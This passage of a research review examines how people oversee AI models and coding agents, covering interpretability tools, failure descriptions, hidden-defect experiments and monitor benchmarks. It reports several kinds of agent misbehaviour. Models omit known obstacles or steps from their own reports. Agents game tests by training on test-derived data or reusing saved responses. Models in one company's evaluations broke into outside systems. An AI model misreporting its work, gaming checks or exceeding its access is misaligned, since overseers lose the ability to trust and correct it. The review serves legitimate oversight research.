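1. They had a small language model answer questions under prompts that demanded a trait, such as empathy, and under prompts that demanded its opposite.
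2. A second model rated the answers, and the researchers kept those that showed the intended behaviour.
3. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that stands for empathy.
4. The score for a new system prompt depends on how far the activations at its last token (a word or part of a word) lie in that direction.

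In an online experiment, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse. People who had a diagram liked it and trusted the chatbot more, but they revised their prompts no differently from people without it.

Karny and colleagues see the misjudgments as a reason to give people such tools. However, they compared people's expectations with the model's internal scores. This shows that the two disagree, but not which better predicts what the chatbot will do. The diagram also increased trust without changing what people did, which is worrying because a supervisor who trusts a system more but checks it no better is probably worse off.

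Many AI products show users the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. These steps could help people check the model's work, even though they are not a faithful record of its computation. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people evaluate answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. The researchers presented the answers in six formats and planted a single error in some of the solutions.

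People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in a plain list of steps. With the preferred formats, they also mistook more correct solutions for wrong ones. They trusted these formats highly and were less willing to check them. Drivers in Singer and Jenness's study had likewise given the best ratings to a demonstration that led them to keep their hands off the wheel more.

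The six formats were not tested on entirely equal terms. For factual questions, Lim and colleagues could plant errors cleanly in only two of them, one of which splits the problem into parts. If factual errors are harder to spot than wrong arithmetic, this would make the split format look worse in the combined results. Still, a plain list of steps has an advantage over a general explanation of language models, because it contains the line where the arithmetic goes wrong.

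Researchers often test interpretability tools without human users. In an "auditing game", they train a model to have a hidden quirk and measure how much a tool helps an auditor find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the auditor is often an AI agent and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted quirks would also find faults that arise naturally. A tool that helps an AI auditor run hundreds of tests may be of little use to a person with one screen and a few minutes.

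People can find a fault inside a model without being able to fix it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compares four methods of using a model's internals to correct its errors in a safety-critical task. The methods failed, even though the model's internals almost perfectly represented the information needed for the right answer. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations based on a model's internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that few have led to better performance. An operator given such an explanation might understand the fault and still have to work around it.

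*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, proposes tests that are much closer to a supervisor's job. People would predict what a model will do with new inputs, identify the causes of its errors, and suggest fixes. In the first two tests, researchers would compare people who have an explanation with people who don't. The experiments with apartment prices show that a prediction test is not enough, because the people who best predicted the model's output were among the worst at correcting its large mistakes.

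According to the review, studies with people are usually expensive, so researchers may be tempted to run very small ones. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) assumes that a convincing but wrong explanation from a language model will mislead the operator who reads it. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested this, and suggest that about ten participants would be enough to find out. That seems optimistic, because the writing-assistant experiment had a pilot of eight people, and the result reversed when its researchers recruited 48.

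## Experiments that tell users when an AI system fails

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a pricing formula, but they could have told them instead not to trust the model's price for a small apartment with several bathrooms. Describing a model's behaviour in this way might succeed where explaining its workings has not. In *From Use to Oversight*, for example, people who understood a writing assistant were no better at catching its errors.

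Most experiments directly relevant to behaviour descriptions date from 2019 to 2023. They used image classifiers, simulations or early language models, so their results are better evidence of how people use such descriptions than of where current models fail.

### Deciding whether to accept advice

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a computer game in which success depends only on knowing when an AI is wrong. Objects move along a production line, and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. Players who accept the recommendation gain 4 cents if it is right and lose 16 cents if it is wrong. They can also press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves.

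If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its recommendation earns on average:

> 4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only when p is above 0.8. Suppose that 20 out of 100 objects are small circles, and that Marvin is much worse at those. (The payoffs come from the game, but the error rates are invented.)

| | Small circles | Other objects | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 80 | 100 |
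| Marvin is right | 6 (30%) | 76 (95%) | 82 (82%) |
| Earnings from accepting every recommendation | −200 cents | 240 cents | 40 cents |

A player who knows only that Marvin is right 82% of the time should accept all of its advice, since 82% is just above the break-even point, and will earn 40 cents. A player who knows both rates presses "compute" for the small circles and earns 240 cents, without knowing why Marvin gets them wrong. The gain depends on the "compute" button, because knowing that advice is probably wrong helps much less when someone has no better way to find the answer.

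### Which patterns of error people can learn

Players in these experiments had to use the feedback after each object to work out when Marvin failed, because nobody told them. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 crowd workers for each version of the game, and on average players came closer to the best possible score as they played.

In a version where Marvin failed on small circles, one player first learned to reject its advice on small red circles. They then lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject the advice on those too, and then made another mistake on a red one. The player needed about 45 rounds to handle small circles of every colour correctly.

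Players scored higher when all of Marvin's errors were on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when they were on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, which gives a player more possible explanations for each mistake.

Players also did better when Marvin made errors only inside the failure condition. In three versions, Marvin was always right outside the condition and was wrong inside it 70%, 85% or 100% of the time. The share of players making the best choice rose towards 100% during the game. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the condition and 15% of the time outside it, and the share stayed close to 50% throughout.

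The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is right 85% of the time, accepting its advice earns an average of 1 cent, so a player who always pressed "compute" gave up almost nothing and had little reason to look for the pattern. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to filter out careless ones, so their results describe people who were fairly good at the game.

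Errors that follow a regular pattern can also look random to a user, because the model may be responding to a feature the user can't see. Bansal and colleagues advise developers choosing between two models of similar accuracy to prefer the one whose errors are easier to predict, and sometimes to accept slightly lower accuracy for this. This advice is sensible for a system with a human supervisor, but it rests on few studies. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

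### Descriptions shown beside each case

Most jobs provide feedback more slowly than the game does, so a written description could spare people many serious mistakes. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 online workers. The workers identified fake hotel reviews, sorted satellite images into ten classes, or named birds from ten species. For each task, 25 worked without AI, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with descriptions of the AI's behaviour.

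Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers said the AI was 90% accurate, but they had scripted its answers. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases from one problem group, and one of five from another. In the third condition, every case from a problem group came with a short note, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

| Task | Problem group | How often the AI was right | Did the note make people more accurate than the AI's answers alone? |
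|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | 40% | No significant difference |
| Hotel reviews | More than three exclamation marks | 20% | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | 40% | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Meadows and golf courses | 20% | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren | 40% | No significant difference |
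| Birds | Two kinds of woodpecker | 20% | Yes |

People who saw only the AI's answers were worse at telling the two woodpecker species apart than people with no AI. The notes helped by removing this disadvantage.

Over all 30 cases, people with the notes were more accurate on the reviews and the birds than people without AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw the AI's answers without notes. On the satellite images, accuracy did not differ overall, probably because people were about 90% accurate by themselves and could spot the AI's mistakes unprompted.

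Cabrera and colleagues think the notes failed on the hotel reviews because people did not know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants apparently made little use of this. A note telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than a percentage. For the birds, the notes named two species that the AI confused, which suggested the other species as the alternative.

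The researchers also believe that the notes led people to rely on the AI more in the 20 ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. This is plausible, since a system seems more dependable when people know where it fails. But they do not report a significant difference in accuracy on these cases between people who had the notes and people who saw only the AI's answers. With 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, both here and in the problem groups.

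The software displayed each note when participants needed it, so they did not have to remember anything or recognise a problem case. Readers of a manual have to do both, so the same descriptions would probably help them less.

### Lessons about where a model fails

Training could help people recognise problem cases without a note. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had crowd workers solve selected examples with an AI's help and generalise from them. Only half of the participants could accurately describe where the AI was weak or strong. That half did better at the task afterwards, but they may have been more capable to begin with.

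Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore gave people the descriptions and automated the work of writing them:

1. The researchers record how people answer without the AI, and when they choose to rely on it.
2. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more, or less, than they do.
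3. A language model describes each group in words. It then revises the description using cases outside the group that seem to fit it and cases inside the group that do not.

In one example, the group was photographs of empty highways at night. The first description did not mention that the roads were empty. After the algorithm found a photograph of a busy city street that resembled the description, the language model added that the highway was uncongested.

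In each lesson, a participant judges an example, finds out whether they and the AI were right, then reads the group's description and browses more of its cases. Participants repeat the lessons they got wrong. Before the lessons, they read a card that lists the AI's inputs, training data, objective, and accuracy, both overall and on particular kinds of case. The card draws on "Hello AI", a 2019 study by Carrie Cai and colleagues of what medical practitioners need to know when they start working with an AI system.

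The lessons improved people's accuracy by 5.2% on one task, which was looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. They had no effect on the other, which was answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. On the exam questions, showing people recommendations about when to use the model's answer, without any lessons, made them less accurate.

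The success with traffic lights is weaker evidence for behaviour descriptions than it seems. Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI and users that did well on some known groups of cases and badly on others, and measured how well the algorithm recovered those groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for the road photographs. The lessons may therefore have helped mainly by giving people practice and feedback, as some of the training in simulated process plants may have done.

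Part of the card was also hard to use because it gave the AI's accuracy as 62% for photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% for photographs with none, when participants were trying to find out whether there was a light. A behaviour description is useful only if people can tell that it applies before they know the answer.

### What people learn by watching

Users of generative AI often have no description of the tool and must judge it by what they see it do. This is difficult because the tool may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

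Participants watched ten demonstrations, guessed each time whether the tool would succeed, and then saw a summary of its results. Depending on the group, the tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The researchers drew a price at random and let participants use the tool at that price if their bid was at least that high. This made it in participants' interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

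If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, the chance would be worth that rate times 50 cents.

| Failures in the demonstrations | Value of the chance at that rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid only 6 cents less after seeing the tool fail half the time than after seeing it fail one time in ten, although the chance they were bidding on was worth 20 cents less. They may have had good reason to bid low when the tool was reliable, because they had to write the instructions themselves and might have doubted that they could.

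Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, but found no significant difference. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones. People may still have noticed which diagrams the tool got wrong. Someone who had seen it fail on simple diagrams should bid little for those and more for complex ones, and the two would largely cancel out in an average. Reporting each group's bids for simple and complex diagrams separately would show whether people had learned the pattern.

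The experiment therefore measured people's general willingness to rely on the tool, which can be a poor guide to whether they should rely on it in a particular case. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of patients with a simulated AI assistant. After each patient, they learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the assistant. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A good behaviour description would let doctors be sceptical of the assistant's diagnoses for one kind of patient without becoming sceptical of all its diagnoses.

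### Warnings, sources and contradictions

The most common behaviour description for language models is a warning that they can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors and found the weakest and most mixed results for such general warnings. In one randomised trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed the model's diagnostic advice. The warning applies to every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt one more than another.

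Blanchard and colleagues consider information about where a system tends to fail more promising. However, among the 18 studies, only Cabrera and colleagues' experiment described the kinds of cases in which a system fails. The review credits that experiment with improvements on all three tasks, but the results do not fully support this. None of the 18 studies repeats the experiment with a language model. Mozannar and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment came closer, but its lessons did not help.

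Users can't tell which of an AI's answers are bad from its overall track record either. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 18 people a chart showing their own and the AI's past performance while they made decisions about meals for people with diabetes. The paper's summary lists the chart among the aids that significantly improved accuracy, but the reported result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.092).

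People can also look for signs of error in the answer itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers that the researchers had prepared using real AI products but attributed to a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether each answer was correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer, not an account of how the model produced it.

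Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less and reduced reliance on incorrect ones, probably because a reader can open a link and check it, while an explanation may only make the answer look complete. Either feature made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. This finding is less certain because Kim and colleagues relied on contradictions that occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers. Those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

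Sources and contradictions are useful because they direct attention to a particular answer, and nobody has to predict where the model will fail. But someone has to open the sources, and an answer can be wrong without contradicting itself.

### When the model changes

The main objection to behaviour descriptions is that they go out of date. A developer who updates a model may fix one failure and introduce another, and a user who has learned the old pattern will then be careful in the wrong places. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats a user's mental model as the expectations they build up over many interactions about which cases the AI gets right. Bansal and colleagues report from related work that an update can make a person and AI perform worse together even if the new version is more accurate, because it makes mistakes where users have learned to trust it.

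The game with Marvin shows how this can happen. Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 82% to 88%. It now gets 19 of the 20 small circles right, but only 5 of the 15 large squares, most of which it used to get right. It gets 64 of the remaining 65 objects right.

| What the player believes | Objects on which the player accepts Marvin's advice | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update: Marvin fails on small circles | All except small circles | 240 cents |
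| After the update, with the old belief | All except small circles | 100 cents |
| After the update, with a new description | All except large squares | 300 cents |

Marvin has improved, but the player who relies on the old description earns less than half as much as before. Bansal and colleagues recommend training new versions to avoid errors on cases that the old version got right. This lets users keep relying on what they have learned, but it may prevent some improvements in accuracy.

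Cabrera and colleagues suggest telling users what has changed. A developer can rerun the same tests on each new version and issue new descriptions. In this example, the new descriptions would raise the player's earnings from 100 cents to 300. They did not test whether people who are used to an old description will read a new one and act on it. A habit learned over months may be hard to drop, especially if the new failure is rare, since drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered.

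According to Cabrera and colleagues, developers can't always readily fix a failure they can describe, because fixing one problem in a model often causes others and the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to find. They add that some failures have persisted for years after developers learned of them. Descriptions of those failures would stay accurate through several updates. Descriptions of other failures are a temporary measure while developers work on a fix.

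The objection that nobody can list every failure is harder to answer. Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only common or serious failures, in simple terms that tell people what to do. They also propose collecting reports from users to find failures that developers have missed. An algorithm like Mozannar and colleagues' could search for more failures, but only among the kinds of cases in its data.

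As with drivers, an incomplete list of failures could make people less alert to the failures it omits. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, any extra reliance on the AI in undescribed cases helped, because they had made the AI 95% accurate on those cases. An experiment could test for harm by leaving one problem group out of the descriptions and checking whether people catch fewer errors in that group than people given no descriptions.

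## Studies of people supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, browsers and code, so its supervisor has more to judge than a chatbot user deciding whether to accept an answer. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to add refunds to a billing program. The agent may read dozens of files, choose a method, rewrite some of the code, run the tests and report that it has finished. The programmer can approve or refuse actions along the way, follow the record of what the agent does, or wait and judge the finished code.

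Approving an agent's actions, reading the record of its work and checking the finished code are all harder than they sound. Frequent requests for approval interrupt other work, and people tire of them. The record can be very long. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) selected 100 real programming sessions for a test in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, and the records averaged about 54,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The finished code may run well even though the agent misunderstood a requirement in its first few minutes.

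### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them every day. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four kinds of oversight.

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What they found difficult |
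|---|---|---|
| A priori control (before giving the agent a task) | Wrote standing instructions about the project and listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked or what happened to their data |
| Co-planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces they could test separately | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
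| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at the agent's actions and written reasoning, and stopped it if it went astray | Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so they had to start again |
| Post hoc review | Read the code, ran tests and asked for corrections | Code they had not written was hard to follow, and each correction meant another review |

Participants rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because participants delegated small tasks that the agent finished quickly. When developers noticed trouble, they often did so through an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. One had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for. Another decided how to guide the agent using a sense of what it usually got right and wrong. These developers had in effect put together their own behaviour descriptions.

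Limits set in advance protect people only if those people know what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that tests the company had believed were isolated were connected to the internet, and that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the connection.

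To save time when reviewing finished work, the developers used four rules of thumb:

1. If the agent's plan is good, its work probably follows the plan.
2. If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
3. A quick look at the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary will reveal any problems.
4. It is reasonable to trust the agent on an unfamiliar subject.

One developer, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, told the researchers, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if both agents tend to make the same mistakes. One participant avoided such shortcuts, reading and approving every line of important code because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked.

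The interviews show what heavy users of agents say they do, but not whether they always do it or how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents that work for longer may also leave supervisors with much more to review than these developers had.

### An experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent's code passes its tests but is wrong. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work, while others only realised they had not been checking when something went wrong. One had paused to verify things after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

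The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in another, and had a hidden defect that the checks did not catch in the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

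In one task, the program had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this error, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code gives $50.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

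| What participants did | Cases (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two without going through all of these stages. Most people did check the agent's work, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. For instance, they reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

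In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants produced evidence that would expose the hidden defect in about half of the cases. Of the 43 defects that remained, 34 were in cases where nobody had produced that evidence. In five more, the evidence was there but the participant did not understand it, and in the last four, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. The paper's conclusion says that participants never produced the revealing evidence, which is too strong, although it is true of most failures.

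A person has to think of a way the code could be wrong before they can choose a test that would reveal it. Knowledge of programming seemed to help with this. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The percentages are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and people rated their own skill. Still, knowing the work an agent is doing may matter more than having used agents a lot.

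### Why confidence was misleading

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work, which the researchers measured by asking them to rate their confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as reading the code or running their own tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect in the work. A company that records only whether an employee reviewed and approved an agent's work measures some behavioural oversight but may know nothing about the other two dimensions.

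The six tasks show how far confidence and effective oversight can come apart.

| Task | Hidden defect | Defects fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Machine status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
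| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treated the same tag in different capitals as two tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People were almost as confident about the class times, where only one of the 12 fixed the defect, as about the other tasks. These averages combine people who fixed the defect, and had good reason to be confident, with people who missed it. In a direct comparison, average confidence was 4.30 after a success and 4.12 after a failure in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. People who left a hidden defect in place rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases.

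Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. The time they took has a similar problem. It averaged 10.8 minutes for the defects they fixed and 5.8 for the ones they missed, but fixing a defect itself takes time. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show who was supervising well.

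Between the two rounds, the researchers showed all participants the results of their first three tasks. Participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, and recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. About nine in ten did some additional checking in both rounds, so the improvement did not come simply from checking more often. One participant, who had expected to do well on all of the first three tasks, said that failing one made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly.

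All participants had read at the start that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. Seeing their own failures may have taught them more than this general warning. But practice could also explain the improvement, because no group did the second round without seeing its results.

The researchers also looked at whether an obvious failure makes people more careful next time. When the hidden defect came immediately after the obvious failure, people fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people became more alert and then quickly relaxed, although they caution that the second group had only six people. But when the hidden defect came before the obvious failure, people fixed 39% of the defects. If their alertness had simply worn off, they should have returned to about that rate, not fallen to 9%.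 Chance, or some difference between the groups, probably accounts for part of the gap.

The experiment may also have made supervision easier than usual. The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, and each task involved a single function that a person could read in full. But one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### Choices that the agent did not mention

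The hidden defects in that experiment violated a written requirement. Agents also have to make choices that the requirements leave open. For instance, an agent analysing survey data might drop every incomplete record. This could be reasonable, but it changes which people the results describe, so the user would probably want to know.

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test whether AI models can find consequential choices of this kind, together with the evidence for them, and bring them to a user's attention. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

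- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from the document describing a program. The monitor has to find what the program does that the document no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to a program that contradict its document but still pass the existing tests. One example replaces exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what a score measures.
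- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only the record from before the objection, and has to identify the choice that the user should have checked.

The monitors were eight AI models, so the results do not show how well people would do. The task was difficult even for the models, which cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases when working from the original record of the real sessions. Sun and colleagues also compared records of different lengths for three of the models, and the average fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest.

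The researchers then gave the monitors a reorganised version of the record. For the sessions, their software groups the user's requests, the agent's actions and its replies, and links each item to its source. With this version, the models found relevant evidence in 37% to 61% of cases. For program code, the software groups conditions, operations and results. This helped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol find the altered code in SilentSwap, raising its score from 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1, but its score for explaining what the alteration did stayed at 0.60. Similarly, some people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment produced the right evidence but misread it.

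Sun and colleagues also connected the software to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the agent had improved its score by training on examples derived from the test data. In another, a check of an online service had passed only because the agent reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. Codex pointed out the main problem in all five cases with the software and in none without it. Because the researchers selected the cases, this shows that the method can work but not how often.

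FeedbackTrace can include only choices that a user eventually noticed and objected to, a limitation that would be hard to avoid. Supervisors may most need help with the choices that nobody noticed.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

A supervisor who can't read the whole record may read the agent's own summary of its work instead. One of the developers in the interviews did this, comparing the summary with the agent's stated reasoning to check that the agent had done the right thing. This check works only if the summary includes what went wrong.

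OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a finding from their system card, OpenAI's published report on the models. The new models performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

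Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI canceled the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had and had not taken.

These findings come from particular models and tests, so they do not show how often agents leave something out in everyday work. They do show that an agent's report is a poor substitute for evidence, especially since more capable models were not necessarily more candid. A supervisor can use the report to decide where to look, but needs to confirm anything important in the files or the record of actions, because even a careful reading of the report won't reveal an obstacle the agent never mentioned.

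### How often a person should have to approve

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the usual way of keeping people in control makes them worse at it. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The information users need is long, technical and scattered, and the agent produces it faster than they can read it. Mitchell and colleagues also extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills from plant operators to people who delegate their work to AI.

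Mitchell and colleagues add a concern that did not apply to chemical plants. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of a model. If tired users approve plans that merely look good, the training counts those plans as successes, and the model could learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. This would make careful oversight even harder.

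This last step is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment. It relies partly on Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, which are not independent support because Samir Passi co-wrote both papers. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence against the hypothesis. Participants got better at finding hidden defects during the session, and those who often delegated work to agents did no worse than others. But a single session can't show how skills change over months, and 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of experience.

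Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and the user is expected to authorise them. This difference is real, but it does not rule out people learning to authorise actions well.

Developers have practical reasons for approving less often. One interviewed developer considered watching and criticising every step "not scalable if I have to move fast", and put the effort into a detailed plan instead. Another looked at the plan and the result and did not care what the agent did in between. Several were happy to let agents run freely on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm. A third developer thought that people could ignore the code completely if they took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured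 everything the designer wanted. That is difficult to achieve. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, every hidden defect got through tests that had left something out.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend letting agents take some actions without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. They also suggest that an agent finish a unit of work before presenting all the changes together. For consequential decisions, however, they want people to do more. Reviewers might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or regularly do the underlying work without AI. Managers could plant known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers still catch them.

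Planting errors would at least measure how effective oversight is, which counting approvals does not. But employers could use the results to judge employees' performance, and people may dislike systems that slow them down. None of the studies compared different approval schedules, so it is uncertain how much less often an agent could ask for approval before supervisors started to miss more errors. The developers' case is strongest for actions that are easy to undo, since reviewing the finished work is too late for an action such as deleting a database.

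### Whether better documentation would have helped

None of these studies varied what human supervisors were told about the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues only interviewed developers. Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether the code was defective and whether the tests revealed it, but gave everyone the same instructions. In SpecGAP, Sun and colleagues removed requirements from documents, but those documents described the task instead of the agent, and only AI models read them. Mitchell and colleagues made an argument without running an experiment.

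Some developers in the interviews lacked information that documentation could supply. One did not know which model their company's agent used, and another was unsure how the agents reasoned. Dhanorkar and colleagues recommend guides to controlling particular aspects of an agent's behaviour, and clear statements of its default settings and limits. Knowing what an agent can delete is clearly useful to someone setting its permissions, but it is less clear that knowing which model it runs on would help anyone find a mistake.

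Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks would be well suited to testing which documentation helps people supervise an agent. Four of the six hidden defects involved repeated entries, such as two requests from the same person, and participants fixed these defects in only 18 of 47 cases. One group could read beforehand that the agent often mishandles repeated entries, while a second learned how the agent works and a third learned only how to use it. The first group would have a good idea of which examples to run, but would still need to interpret the results. The class times and billing tasks have no defects of this kind, so they would show whether the warning made people less careful about everything it did not mention.

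## What documents for AI supervisors contain and what the evidence says they should

Developers publish a lot about their AI models and agents, mostly for people deciding whether to buy, build on or regulate a model. A programmer supervising an agent has narrower questions, such as whether it can delete the customer database and what remains unchecked when it reports "tests passed". Some of the answers are in the published documents, but rarely in one place.

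### Model cards and system cards

Many of these documents descend from the model card, a one- or two-page record that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were responding to failures discovered only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The documentation for such models, if it existed, contained very little about how well they performed.

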